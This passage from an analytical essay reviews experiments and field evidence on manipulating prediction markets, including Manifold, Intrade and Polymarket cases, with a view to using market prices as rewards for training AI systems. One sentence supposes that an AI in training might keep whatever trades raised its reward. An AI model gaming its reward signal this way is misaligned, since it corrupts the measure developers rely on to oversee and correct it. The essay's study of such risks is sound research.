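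Veiga and Vorsatz (2008), in *Aggregation and Dissemination of Information in Experimental Asset Markets*, studied an attempt to push the price up early in each round. In half of their 36 sessions, a robot trader bought ten of the 48 shares near the start of each five-minute round and later sold those ten and four others it already owned. The robot had no information about whether the asset was worth 125, 375 or 525 units. The students knew that an uninformed robot was present, but not what it would do.

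The robot raised the average price significantly in only one case, when four of the 12 students knew the exact value and that value was the lowest. Veiga and Vorsatz conclude that the uninformed students treated early buying as informative only when they thought it might come from someone who knew the value. The robot never changed the average final price, partly because it stopped trading 50 seconds before the end and was no longer holding the price up. It also made money, and it earned more than the typical uninformed student in every version of the experiment.

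### Suspicion without manipulation

In half the rounds in four of their sessions, Comerton-Forde and Putniņš told the traders that there might be a manipulator when there was none. The possibility alone made the market less liquid. This counts somewhat against the prediction that manipulation attracts more informed trading, although these traders could not buy more information.

Choo and colleagues measured how suspicion affects people who use a price. They ran 14 sessions of 14 rounds each, for a total of 196 markets, with eight traders and four managers in each session. In each round, one of three states was true, and traders bought and sold a contract for each state. The contract for the true state paid 10 units. Half of the traders learned that one of the two false states was false, and the other half learned this about the other false state. The managers had no private information. They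 watched the prices of completed trades and then voted either for a policy that matched one of the states or for the status quo.

The right policy earned each manager 400 units, a wrong one cost 400, and the status quo earned 100. Voting for a policy is therefore worthwhile only if $400p - 400(1-p) > 100$, which requires the manager to be more than 62.5% sure that it is right. In the manipulated rounds, two of the eight traders earned 1,000 units if the managers adopted a policy that those two traders knew to be wrong. In seven sessions, everyone learned at the start of each round whether manipulators were active. In the other seven, the managers and ordinary traders knew only that there was a 50% chance that manipulators were active.

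| | No manipulators, and everyone knows it | No manipulators, but people suspect them | Manipulators, and everyone knows it | Manipulators, and people suspect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state has the highest price | 92.9% | 95.2% | 75% | 68% |
| Votes that follow the highest price | 89.3% | 75.6% | 58.9% | 58.0% |
| Managers' average gain from their own votes | 312 | 237 | Below 100 | Below 100 |
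| Gain from always following the highest price | 343 | 374 | About 200 | About 140 |

The second column shows the effect of suspicion alone. The highest price pointed to the true state at least as often as it did when everyone knew the market had no manipulator, but managers followed it less and gave up more than a third of what they could have earned. Votes for the status quo rose from 2.4% to 13.1% (p = 0.045). Managers adopted the right policy in 76% of these markets, compared with 93% when they knew there was no manipulator, but the evidence for that difference is weaker (p = 0.065).

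Prices may have been less accurate in a way that did not affect their ranking. They were within one unit of the correct values 45% of the time when everyone knew there were no manipulators and 29% of the time when people suspected them. With only seven sessions of each kind, this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The managers needed to know only which price was highest, but a price reward uses the number itself, so it would be more sensitive to any such loss of accuracy.

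When manipulators were present, the managers did worse than if they had never looked at the market. They often voted against the policy with the highest price, even though it was the right one more often than not. They could also have learned which prices to trust. In 28 manipulated markets, the highest price was at least four times the second highest, and the policy with that price was right in 25 of them. The manipulators earned an average of 605 units when everyone knew about them and 667 when people only suspected them. They would have earned 250 if they had left the market alone and the managers had chosen the right policy.

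Choo and colleagues also describe experiments by Maciejovsky and Budescu (2020), which compared markets with group discussion when some participants had reasons to mislead. The markets produced better answers, but participants and outside observers trusted the groups more.

The managers in Choo and colleagues' experiment lost trust in accurate prices. A training algorithm will not, because it uses whatever number it receives, but the developer might. A developer who knows that the trainee has a trading account may give the price less weight, or stop using it, even in months when nobody has tampered with it. Traders who suspect manipulation could also offer to buy and sell less, which would make the price cheaper to move.

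### Students, clues and three-minute rounds

These experiments are good evidence about whether traders correct a bias when they already have the necessary information between them. They do not test Hanson and Oprea's claim that manipulation leads more people to do research by making it more profitable, and any gain in accuracy in their argument depends on that claim. The experimenters gave out every clue for free, and no trader could learn more by working harder. They also fixed the number of traders and the size of each account, so a wealthy outsider who noticed a wrong price could not enter the market and bet against it. A real market might correct itself better if it were large enough to attract researchers and wealthy outsiders.

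Other features of Deck and colleagues' experiment also made manipulation harder. Each manipulator had only four rounds to practise, while an AI in training might make thousands of attempts and keep whatever raised its reward. The experimenters also fixed each asset's value in advance, so nobody could change it, and the manipulators could not publish false clues.

Deck and colleagues' result deserves some caution because it comes from a single session. All thirty forecasters watched the same eight traders and four manipulators, so the session provides only one observation of how a market responds to manipulation. A different group of traders might have resisted the manipulators better.

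The contracts were also simpler than some a developer might want. The city could choose between two construction plans by listing a separate contract for each, building the plan with the higher price and cancelling the bets on the other. Teschner et al., in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, ran laboratory tests of markets like this and suggest that manipulation may not be a major issue there.

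Simulations like the one in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* can include much larger bets than students can place, but researchers have to assume how far traders follow the price, which experiments with people can measure. Neither method can establish how long a distorted price would last on a real exchange, where new traders have days or weeks to notice it.

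## Field evidence on how long a pushed price stays pushed

To study how prices on real exchanges recover from a push, researchers have placed their own bets and examined the records of markets that someone seems to have attacked. Their results are relevant to two of the five premises: that informed traders know things they did not learn from the price, and that they have time to act before anyone reads the price.

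### Pushes that disappeared within a day

For *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1998) placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at horse racing tracks and then cancelled them. Winning bettors at these tracks share a pool of all the stakes, so a horse's odds shorten as people bet more on it. Camerer compared each horse he bet on with a similar one at similar odds. The bets visibly moved the odds and drew slightly more money to the chosen horse, but after he cancelled them the net effect was close to zero and statistically insignificant. He concluded that some bettors had taken the bets as information and others had not, and that their reactions roughly offset each other.

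Because Camerer withdrew the money himself, nobody else had to spend anything to bring the odds back. His experiment tested only whether a large bet persuades people, and at a racetrack a large early bet gives them little reason to think the bettor knows something. Rhode and Strumpf (2006) point out in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* that most of the money arrives just before the race. Someone with inside information has good reason to wait until then, because an early bet could attract followers and reduce the payout.

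Rhode and Strumpf also report an experiment in which the bets stayed in place. During the 2000 presidential campaign, one of them made 11 sets of trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets, about ten days apart. Each set backed a party chosen using a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index, so the trades carried no information about the election. They totaled $3,116, or about 2% of all trading in those markets. On average, the price moved by about 4% in the first half hour. Half of that change had disappeared within two hours, and all of it within twelve.

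Some pushes lasted about a day, including those late in the campaign. Prices also recovered slowly when the experimenter traded in two linked markets at once, one for which candidate would get the most votes and one for the candidates' shares of the vote. A real insider would have wanted to trade in both, so other traders had more reason to believe these bets were informed. When the price moved in only one market, traders could compare it with the price in the other, which stayed roughly the same.

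The fastest recovery came after a much larger push. On 15 October 2004, a single trader on the exchange TradeSports sold so many contracts on George W. Bush's re-election that the price fell from 54 to 10 within minutes. Rhode and Strumpf calculated that the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero five minutes after the attack began. A 13-point drop a month earlier had taken about 45 minutes to fade. The October attack cost about $20,000 and did get newspaper coverage, while a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* would have cost $200,000.

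Rhode and Strumpf also studied election betting in New York between 1880 and 1944, when party operatives bet openly and often accused each other of rigging the odds. They collected 3,701 daily prices from newspapers and found 19 charges of outright manipulation. In presidential races, a charge that Democrats had pushed up their candidate's price typically came with a rise of about 12 points over two days, most of which disappeared the next day. But when Rhode and Strumpf included races for governor and mayor, the Democratic price was still above its earlier range five days later. They suggest that manipulation had longer-lasting effects in local races, which drew less than half as much betting as presidential ones.

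### A price that one trader held down

On Intrade, TradeSports' successor, one trader seems to have kept a price wrong for hours while everyone could see a better one. *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) analyzes the record of every trade in Intrade's market on the 2012 presidential election. One of the 6,300 accounts bet only on Mitt Romney or against Barack Obama. It supplied about a third of the money bet on Romney in the last two weeks and lost almost $6.9 million.

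On the afternoon of election day, this trader's standing orders filled the order book. They included offers to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at prices of 70 and 71, so anyone who wanted to push the price above 71 had to buy them all first. Obama's price on Intrade barely moved for several hours, while on Betfair, a larger exchange that listed almost the same contract, it mostly rose as news came in. The trader spent more than $375,000 holding down the Intrade price in the 90 minutes after 7.30 p.m. and then withdrew. The price quickly jumped to the Betfair level.

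Traders knew about the distortion, since people were posting screenshots of the strange order book that afternoon and the Betfair price was public. But buying through the wall of orders at 7.30 would have taken more than $100,000, and traders could not get new money into their Intrade accounts at short notice. Rothschild and Sethi think the trader may also have kept up a smaller distortion for several days. They cannot rule out that he believed Romney would win, although he could have backed him more cheaply on Betfair.

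The Intrade trader used standing orders, which others had to buy out before the price could move, whereas after a single large purchase other traders can correct the price at their own pace. In October 2004, the TradeSports price recovered as soon as the selling ended. The Intrade price also recovered as soon as the trader withdrew, but he chose when to withdraw.

### What the price would otherwise have been

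Most of these cases lack a control group of similar markets that nobody pushed, so researchers have to guess what the price would have been without the push. Suppose someone pushes the desalination contract from 60 to 66 cents, and a week later it is back at 60. Traders may have undone the push, or bad news may have lowered the price while the push lasted. If the company supplying the pumps went bankrupt that week, for example, the price might have dropped to 54 without the push, in which case the full six-cent effect remains. If the price instead stays at 66, the push may have lasted, or it may have faded while good news raised the price.

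This problem is smallest when a price collapses and recovers within minutes, since little else is likely to have happened. It is worst in the New York data, where the events are newspaper accusations of manipulation. Reporters may have been more likely to suspect manipulation when the odds jumped for no obvious reason, and such jumps might often have reversed anyway. Rhode and Strumpf accept that real news could have caused some of the jumps. For Intrade, Betfair's price is a rough control, but Romney's price had been higher on Intrade for months, so the trader may not have caused the whole gap.

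The Iowa experiment dealt with part of the problem by choosing sides at random, which makes it unlikely that the trades lined up with the news. But it had only 11 pushes, all in one election. In so small a sample, daily price changes can easily hide a lasting effect of a point or two, so an effect that is no longer statistically significant may still be present.

### Random pushes in 817 markets

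*How manipulable are prediction markets?*, by the economists Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi, reports the first field experiment large enough to separate the effect of pushing a price from the effect of news. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they chose 817 markets on Manifold, a website where users create and settle their own questions and trade in a currency called mana. They randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. In the first group they bought "yes" contracts until the price had risen by 5 percentage points, in the second they bought "no" contracts until it had fallen by 5 points, and they left the third alone. They then recorded the prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

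The three groups were equally likely to get good and bad news, so any lasting difference in their average prices must come from the bets. Immediately after the bets, prices in the raised markets were 10 points higher than in the lowered ones, adjusted for starting prices.

| Time since the bets | Gap between raised and lowered markets | 95% confidence interval | Share of the gap that has closed |
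|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | | |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 6.6 to 8.4 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 5.1 to 8.6 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 2.9 to 8.2 | 44% |

By the last reading, 46 of the markets had settled at 0 or 100%, where a bet made two months earlier should no longer affect the price. In the other 771 markets, the gap was 5.9 points. This surprised the experimenters, who had guessed in their preregistered plan that the gap would be about 3 points after a week.

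A planner rewarded with the price would want to push it up, and the effect of upward pushes can be measured separately by comparison with the control group. After a week, the raised markets were still about 4.4 points above where they would otherwise have been, so traders had removed only about an eighth of the push. The lowered markets were 3.1 points below where they would otherwise have been. The difference between the two directions could be due to chance (p = 0.124).

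These figures are precise because they come from 817 markets. The standard error of the one-week gap was 0.45 points. With only 11 markets, it would have been close to 4 points, and the same lasting effect could easily have looked like noise.

The markets were small, with an average of 27 traders. Rasooly and Rozzi left out markets with fewer than 10 traders and those where a 5-point move would have cost more than 200 mana, or $2 at the rate users could buy it. The questions covered politics, wars, sport and celebrities, and the most common subject was artificial intelligence, with 103 markets.

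### What a five-point push costs

Manifold's automated market maker uses a different formula from Hanson's. For markets that open at 50%, the formula is the constant-product rule. The market maker holds a reserve of $y$ "yes" contracts and $n$ "no" contracts, and the price of "yes" is $n/(n+y)$. With 1,000 of each, the price is 50%.

A buyer who pays $x$ units for "yes" contracts adds to both reserves at first. Since one "yes" and one "no" together always pay exactly 1 unit, the program can turn the $x$ units into $x$ contracts of each kind. It then gives the buyer $q$ "yes" contracts, enough to bring the product of the two reserves back to its old value:

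$$(y + x - q)(n + x) = yn$$

The price reaches 55% when the "no" reserve is $0.55/0.45 \approx 1.22$ times the "yes" reserve. Because their product stays at 1,000,000, the program then holds about 1,105.5 "no" contracts and 904.5 "yes" contracts. The "no" reserve has grown by what the buyer paid, so the push costs about 106 units. The buyer receives $1{,}000 + 105.5 - 904.5 \approx 201$ "yes" contracts.

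If the true chance is 50%, those contracts are worth about 100.5 units on average, so the manipulator expects to lose only about 5 units. On Manifold, that would have been 5 cents. An informed trader who pushed the price back to 50% could expect to earn no more than that.

The argument that manipulators subsidise informed traders depends on the size of the subsidy, since few people will research a question for 5 cents. The manipulator's expected loss grows roughly with the square of the push. Moving the same market from 50% to 60% costs about 225 units, of which the manipulator expects to lose 21, four times the expected loss from a push half as large. A small push therefore costs a manipulator little relative to its size, and it leaves little profit for anyone who corrects it. If the reserves were ten times as large, all of these amounts would be too.

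### Traders who believe the price

Rasooly and Rozzi explain the persistence with a model in which traders have limited money, dislike risk and may learn from the price. The simplest version has 11 traders with 100 units each, whose estimates of the event's probability are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. After an outsider pushes the price from 50% to 55%, the traders take turns adjusting their bets. The price moves about 40% of the way back and stops, even though nobody has changed their mind. Traders bet more against a price they think is too high, but because they are risk-averse and have only 100 units each, they don't bet enough to remove the whole push. With 61 traders, the price moves 82% of the way back.

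Learning weakens this correction. In a second version, each trader's belief becomes a weighted average:

$$\text{new belief} = \lambda \times \text{price} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{own opinion}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.6, a trader who thought the chance was 50% and sees a price of 55% raises their estimate to 53%, treating the manipulator's purchase as evidence. The contract now looks overpriced by 2 points instead of 5, so the trader has less reason to bet against it. In the simulations, a moderate amount of learning from the price does little harm, but heavy reliance on it does a lot.

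| Weight on the price ($\lambda$) | Share of the push that 11 traders undo |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 37% |
| 0.4 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 26% |
| 0.8 | 16% |
| 1 | 0% |

Learning from prices is usually sensible, because insiders cause some of the unexplained rises. If this learning helps a push last, markets should recover better when traders can find an estimate elsewhere. About 9% of the questions in the experiment also appeared on Metaculus, whose crowd forecasts Manifold's users often discuss. In these markets, 47% of the gap closed within a week, about twice as much as in the others. More active markets also recovered better.

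| Type of market | Gap closed after a week | Gap closed in the other markets | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question also on Metaculus | 47% | 23% | 0.096 |
| More trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.041 |
| More traders | 33% | 17% | 0.056 |
| More comments | 31% | 16% | 0.071 |
| More trading in total | 31% | 19% | 0.191 |

Every row except the Metaculus comparison splits the markets at the median. Only the difference for recent trading is significant at the 5% level. Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign these characteristics at random, so questions that also appear on Metaculus may also be more interesting or better worded. Still, traders in Iowa and on Betfair also had a second price to look at. The Intrade case shows the limits of this help, because traders can see from a second price that the first is wrong and still lack the money to correct it.

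Another explanation for the persistence is that many of the markets had no active traders to respond. According to the plan for a follow-up experiment, only 104 of the 556 markets in the raised and lowered groups had any trades in the day before the bet. If nobody trades, the price stays where the last trade left it, whatever people believe. But belief or lack of money must account for some of the effect, because about half of the gap remained after a week in the markets where people had been trading.

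Whether traders believed the pushed price or had not looked at it, the developer would be using an uncorrected price as the reward. The remedies would differ, though, because paying people to visit a market does little good if they trust the price they see.

### Pushes with redeemable currency

Mana could not be turned back into dollars, so the experiment might have failed to attract people who trade for money. Manifold's users had some financial incentive, because they could donate their winnings to charity at 100 mana to the dollar. In April 2024 the site announced that, after a grace period, it would cut the value of donated mana to a tenth of that. Over the following week, the number of donations to the most popular charity fund rose more than a hundredfold, which suggests that users cared what their mana was worth.

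Rasooly and Rozzi ran a better test after Manifold introduced a second currency that users could redeem for about a dollar a unit, less a 5% fee. Between December 2024 and February 2025, they randomly pushed prices up or down by 4 points in 110 markets that used this currency. They chose 4 points because their first paper was already circulating and a series of 5-point moves might have looked suspicious. The bets averaged $15.72, and the largest was $175. There were too few suitable markets for a control group.

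The initial gap of 8 points fell to 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six, so traders had closed about 42% of it. This is faster than in the main experiment, but the sample was small, and the confidence interval for the final gap runs from 1.8 to 7.5 points. Trading activity seems to explain the faster recovery, and the type of currency made no clear difference. Among markets with some trading in the previous day, prices recovered about as fast with mana (51% in a week) as with redeemable currency (43%).

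Correcting a push was a little more profitable in these markets than in the mana markets. Under the constant-product rule, a trader who undid an average push in a market near 50% could expect to earn about 60 cents. That is a small reward for working out that a price is 4 points too high, so the stakes were still small even though the follow-up replaced play money with real money.

### A rich trader with a fixed opinion

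No researcher has the budget to repeat the experiment on the largest markets. In 2024, a French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump's election on Polymarket. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, by Bridget Smart and colleagues, studies such a trader, or "whale", in an agent-based model, a simulation in which artificial traders follow simple rules. At every step, 100 ordinary bettors receive a noisy but unbiased signal about the election, revise their beliefs and bet more when they think the price is further from the truth. The whale never changes its opinion.

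A short calculation gives the average error. In a simplified version of the model, each trader's order is proportional to the trader's money and to the gap between the trader's belief and the price $m$. The ordinary bettors believe the right price $v$ on average. If the whale believes $W$ and holds a share $\rho$ of all the money, buying and selling balance when

$$(1-\rho)(v - m) + \rho(W - m) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m - v = \rho\,(W - v)$$

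The price error equals the whale's share of the money times the error in the whale's estimate. For example, a whale who holds 40% of the money and overvalues a contract by 10 cents keeps the price about 4 cents too high.

In the full simulation, Smart and colleagues found that a whale needed about 40% of the money to cause a meaningful error, which they take as a sign of resilience. But that figure depends on how wrong the whale is. Their whale thought a contract worth 50 cents was worth 60. By the same formula, a whale who behaved as if it were worth $1 could cause the same 4-cent error with 8% of the money. Someone who wants a high price for its own sake is more like the second whale. Even in the tests without a whale, the model's prices missed the truth by between 7 and 30 cents, which makes a small distortion hard to see.

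The simulations also varied how far ordinary bettors follow the price (herding) and how slowly they take in new evidence (stubbornness). When a whale with 30% of the money distorted the price, small and moderate amounts of herding hardly delayed the recovery. Very strong herding made the recovery slow and unstable, and the price could swing back and forth. High stubbornness also prolonged the error. If a bettor gives the price a weight of $h$ and gives their old belief a fraction $s$ of the remaining weight, new evidence gets a weight of $(1-h)(1-s)$. In a simplified version, an error generally fades as long as this weight is above zero, but it fades slowly if the weight is small.

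This helps reconcile the model with the results on Manifold. Every bettor in the simulation receives new evidence at each step without having to look for it, which keeps pulling beliefs back towards the right price. On a quiet question about a streamer or a local building project, weeks may pass without new evidence appearing, and a trader who wants some has to look for it. A push that would fade in the simulation can therefore last until someone does.

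The simulation partly supports the idea of a subsidy, since well-informed bettors made higher returns when a whale was present. But the number of bettors was fixed, so these returns could not attract new ones. The whale also bet sensibly on a mistaken belief, without considering its effect on the price. A trader who was trying to manipulate the price could probably have a larger effect with the same money.

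### From small markets to large ones

Among the small markets in Rasooly and Rozzi's data, those with more traders and more trading recovered better from a push. But even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, only 37% of the gap had closed after a week. Rasooly and Rozzi still expect a push of a given size to last longer in a very large market, because undoing it would take more money, which risk-averse traders may not want to commit, and because an expensive bet looks more like it came from an informed trader.

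Evidence from larger exchanges does not settle how long a pushed price lasts. The 2004 push on TradeSports was far bigger than any on Manifold, and traders undid it within minutes, possibly because it was so large. A candidate's chances do not fall from 54% to 10% on an afternoon without major news, so traders could tell that something was wrong, and each contract they bought at 10 offered a large expected profit. A rise from 50% to 55% could reflect ordinary news. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that lasting effects are limited when a push is tiny, because it moves the price too little, or huge, because nobody believes it.

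They also think their results understate what a determined manipulator could do. They made one bet of the same size in each market and then left. A manipulator could bet again whenever the price slipped, as the Intrade trader appears to have done, and could vary the amounts to look less suspicious. This costs more in larger markets, and the Intrade trader's losses show how expensive it can get when many people are willing to take the other side.

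Most of the markets that a developer would need for training are small. A contract on one desalination plant would have more in common with Manifold's questions than with a market on a presidential race. It would probably attract few visitors and have no counterpart on another exchange, and its price would be cheap to move.

These studies disagree mostly about what happens after the first hour, which is too late to matter to a developer who reads the price an hour after publishing a plan. Traders in the Iowa market reliably corrected pushed prices, but they took two hours to undo half of a push. In the redeemable markets on Manifold, almost three-quarters of the gap remained after a day. Apart from the racetrack bets, which Camerer cancelled himself, the only pushes described here that faded within an hour were the two on TradeSports, in a market that drew more than $15 million of trading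 and national press attention.

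## Changing what the contract pays on

In the field studies, traders moved prices but did not interfere with the races, elections and other events themselves. A manipulator who overpaid for contracts could therefore expect to lose money to whoever sold them. That expected loss depends on the fourth premise of the subsidy argument, that the manipulator cannot change what the contract pays on. If the manipulator can change it, the bet can be profitable, and well-informed traders may have good reason to bet on the same side.

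### Betting alongside the manipulator

Suppose the desalination contract trades at 60 cents, and the engineer who saw the pumps fail thinks the plant has a 40% chance of supplying water on time. The contractor has a friend who keeps the city's water register. If the plant isn't ready by 30 June, there is an even chance that the friend will enter it as open anyway. The contract therefore pays with probability

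$$0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.50 = 0.70$$

The contractor expects to make 10 cents on every contract bought at 60 cents. An engineer who knows only about the pumps sells at that price, expecting a profit of 20 cents, but loses 10 cents on average. An engineer who also knows about the friend buys.

In Kyle's market, a manipulator's orders are noise because they are unrelated to $v$, the probability that the contract will pay. The contractor's orders are now closely related to $v$, which makes the contractor an informed trader, so the market makers are right to raise the price when the contractor buys.

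Extra research doesn't help the city either, because traders profit most from finding out what the contractor has arranged. As more traders learn about the arrangement, the price approaches 70 cents, which accurately predicts what the register will show but is a poor guide to whether the water is drinkable.

A larger market is harder to move by betting, but it offers more to anyone who can change the result. In the order book described earlier, 1,000 contracts cost $641. At a 70% chance of paying out, they are worth $700, so the friend's help is worth $59 to the contractor. If the contractor could buy 100,000 contracts at 60 cents each, the same help would be worth $10,000.

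### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

The most detailed evidence comes from *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, by David Dai and Ruizhe Jia of Stanford and Shihao Yu of Singapore Management University. They studied a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window is at or above its price at the start, and nothing otherwise. A new window opens every five minutes, day and night. Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges, supplies both prices.

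Someone who holds "up" contracts can buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push the closing price above the starting price. The increase needed is often small, since Bitcoin moved by only 0.066% from start to finish in the median window. Trading on a single exchange can be enough, because other traders quickly remove price differences between exchanges. The price on Binance, the largest exchange, was typically within about 0.025% of Chainlink's.

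Polymarket launched the contract on 12 February 2026. Dai and colleagues compared Bitcoin trading on Binance over the next eight weeks with 100 days in 2025, before Polymarket listed any contracts of this kind. They measured net order flow, the size of the gap between buying and selling. After the launch, net order flow in the last ten seconds of a window rose by 50% relative to the rest of the window.

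Late trading was heaviest where it could decide the bet. In about 6% of windows, the contract still cost between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end. Late order flow in these windows, again relative to the rest of the window, was 3.9 times as large as in the others.

About a quarter of the late price move in the near-even windows reversed within the next ten seconds, as did about a tenth in the other windows. No such reversal occurred before the launch. There is no reason for a price change caused by news to reverse, so some of this trading was probably not based on news. But most of each move remained, which suggests that ordinary trading accounted for much of the late price change.

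### Why the late push pays

Dai and colleagues also built a model of the two linked markets. In it, Bitcoin's true value is $1 above or below the line that decides the contract. One order arrives in the contract market, and then two arrive in the Bitcoin market. The contract pays if the closing Bitcoin price, plus a little random noise, is above the line. Some Bitcoin orders come from an informed trader and the rest are random. The manipulator knows nothing about Bitcoin's value but sometimes buys the contract and then places the last Bitcoin order.

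If the first Bitcoin order is a purchase, the price is already above the line and the manipulator does nothing. If it is a sale, the manipulator considers buying Bitcoin, which is worthwhile when

$$h(a) - h(s) > a - s$$

Here $s$ is the Bitcoin price before the push, $a$ is the higher price the manipulator pays, and $h(x)$ is the chance that the contract pays if Bitcoin closes at $x$. The left side is the expected gain on the contract, and the right side is the overpayment for Bitcoin.

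In the paper's numerical example, 30% of ordinary Bitcoin orders come from the informed trader. A sale leaves the price 30 cents below the line, where the contract is certain to pay nothing. The manipulator's purchase lifts the price to about 3 cents below the line, where the noise gives the contract a 37% chance of paying. The manipulator overpays by 27 cents to raise the contract's expected payout by 37 cents.

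The subsidy argument still holds within the Bitcoin market. The manipulator is a noise trader there and loses money, which makes Bitcoin easier for others to trade. The contract more than repays that loss. After paying 50 cents for the contract, the manipulator expects an overall profit of about 5 cents. In the example, the manipulator enters only about 4% of the time, because dealers who expected more manipulation would respond less to late purchases.

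Other people who buy the contract lose money even in windows without a manipulator. Suppose the first Bitcoin order is a sale and an ordinary trader then buys. If manipulators didn't exist, the price would return to the line and the contract would have an even chance of paying. But because dealers suspect a push, they raise the price less, and the chance is 37%. Averaged over every sequence of orders, a contract that costs 50 cents is worth only 47 cents.

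By the paper's formulas, the dealer in the contract collects about 73% of what these buyers lose, because the dealer still charges 50 cents. The manipulator keeps another 7% as profit, and the remaining 20% covers the manipulator's losses on Bitcoin.

The model also predicts that the closing Bitcoin price becomes less informative. This result is less secure because it depends partly on the assumptions that the manipulator places the last order, which an informed trader might otherwise have placed, and that the frequency of informed orders is fixed. Because that frequency is fixed, the model leaves out the extra research that Hanson and Oprea's argument relies on.

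### Near-certain bets that lost

To find the windows most likely to contain a push, Dai and colleagues divided the net order flow in the last ten seconds by the typical ten-second flow earlier in the same window. This calculation uses neither the contract's price nor the result. They classed the top tenth, 1,613 of 16,073 windows, as manipulated. These windows were quieter than usual until the end, and 44% of them fell on weekends, compared with 27% of the others. An order of a given size moves the price more at quiet times.

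A large late push often beat the side that traders had expected to win.

| Favourite's chance ten seconds before the end | Underdog wins in normal windows | Underdog wins when a large late push backs it |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41.4% | 65.4% |
| 60–70% | 29.1% | 68.3% |
| 70–80% | 17.7% | 54.3% |
| 80–90% | 8.7% | 54.4% |
| 90–100% | 1.0% | 34.2% |

The last row covers 304 pushes against a side whose market price implied at least a 90% chance of winning. About a third succeeded, while such upsets happened in 1% of normal windows.

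These figures show that late trading decided many bets, but not why people traded. Genuine news or a large ordinary order would also help the underdog. In the same near-certain windows, 300 large pushes backed the favourite, almost as many as opposed it. A manipulator gains little by helping a side that has already nearly won, so some of the windows classed as manipulated probably contained ordinary large orders.

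Because Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, Dai and colleagues could also calculate the profit of each wallet, the blockchain equivalent of an account. They labelled a wallet a manipulator if it had traded in at least five manipulated windows and made at least $2,000 in them. Of the 243,155 wallets, 821 met both criteria.

| | Profit in manipulated windows | Profit in normal windows |
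|---|---|---|
| 821 suspected manipulators | $8.2 million | $0.1 million |
| 227 market makers | −$0.6 million | $3.1 million |
| Everyone else | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

Ordinary traders as a group lost $4,715 per manipulated window and $221 per normal one. The totals make this gap look much smaller because there were nine times as many normal windows.

The $8.2 million figure warrants some caution because, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, a trader could pass their test by luck. Any group chosen because it won in certain windows will tend to look skilled in those windows and ordinary elsewhere, and removing the winners makes everyone else look worse. The results of the bets don't have this problem, because the windows were selected without regard to who won.

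### The hedging explanation

Dealers might have caused the late trading by hedging. A dealer who sells "up" contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises, and can offset this risk by buying Bitcoin. If many dealers did so near the end of a window, they could unintentionally push the price above the level at which the contracts pay.

Dai and colleagues reply that the pushes often came when dealers had almost nothing to hedge. When one side is more than 90% likely to win with ten seconds left, a small change in the Bitcoin price hardly affects the contract's value. Yet pushes overturned these bets a third of the time. A dealer might need to hedge after a push has brought the price back near the line, but that need can't have caused the push.

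They also reply that the timing doesn't fit hedging. Dealers built up their exposure gradually, reaching about 1,350 contracts as the last ten seconds began. But net Bitcoin trading on Binance was still close to zero at 215 seconds, and about $1.7 million came in the last ten seconds. This reply is weaker, because a contract near even odds becomes more sensitive to the Bitcoin price as time runs out, so a dealer may have some reason to hedge late. That explanation is hard to apply to the near-certain bets that were overturned.

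### Settling on a 60-second average

Bloomberg reported on the first version of the study in July 2026, and two weeks later Polymarket announced a new settlement rule. The five-minute contract switched from prices at a single instant to 30-second averages for a week, and then to 60-second averages from 14 August. Raising the price by 0.06% for the last ten seconds raises a 60-second average by only 0.01%.

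Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change with 79 days under the 60-second rule. Using their earlier test for manipulators, they identified 921 wallets in the first period and followed them into the second.

| | 79 days before | 79 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in late order flow since 2025 | 30% | 13% |
| Windows with a large late push | 10.3% | 6.2% |
| Underdog wins with a large push, favourite at least 90% likely | 27.1% | 2.5% |
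| Underdog wins in normal windows, favourite at least 90% likely | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Profit of the 921 wallets in manipulated windows | $7.4 million | $8,000 |
| Profit of the 921 wallets in all windows | $6.3 million | $0.4 million |

The fall in profit from $7.4 million to $8,000 exaggerates the effect of the reform. The test picked these wallets for their success in the first period, so some decline was likely anyway. Only 323 of them were still trading after the change, and the owners of the rest could have opened new wallets. The underdog's win rate does not depend on which wallets the test tracked, but averaging would weaken the effect of any late trade, whatever its purpose.

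The change in trading on Binance is better evidence of motive. Before the reform, late order flow in the near-even windows was 3.3 times as large as in other windows, but afterwards there was no detectable difference. News about Bitcoin doesn't depend on how Polymarket settles its bets, so traders must have been responding to the contract. Averaging would also reduce the need to hedge in the final seconds, so the change in order flow alone doesn't rule out hedging. But together with the overturned near-certain bets, it makes manipulation a much more likely explanation than hedging.

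Dai and colleagues found little sign that the manipulators adapted by spreading their purchases over the full minute. Some trading moved earlier, but it wasn't concentrated in the windows where it could decide the result.

Longer contracts also seem to help. When Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract ran without the five-minute one, late order flow at its settlement times rose by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price. In the model, a push matters only if earlier purchases and sales have nearly balanced. When 30% of orders are informed, as in the example, this happens half the time after one order, 15% of the time after ten and about 1% after fifty.

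Both remedies depend on Bitcoin having a continuous price set by many traders. They would not work for the desalination contract, which depends on one entry in a register. A single entry can't be averaged, and a longer contract would give the contractor more time to try to influence the clerk.

### A weather sensor and a war correspondent

Two cases from 2026 involved a single source of this kind. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) describes a trader who made $21,398 from a $119 bet on the highest temperature in Paris on 15 April. Polymarket settled these contracts using a sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport.

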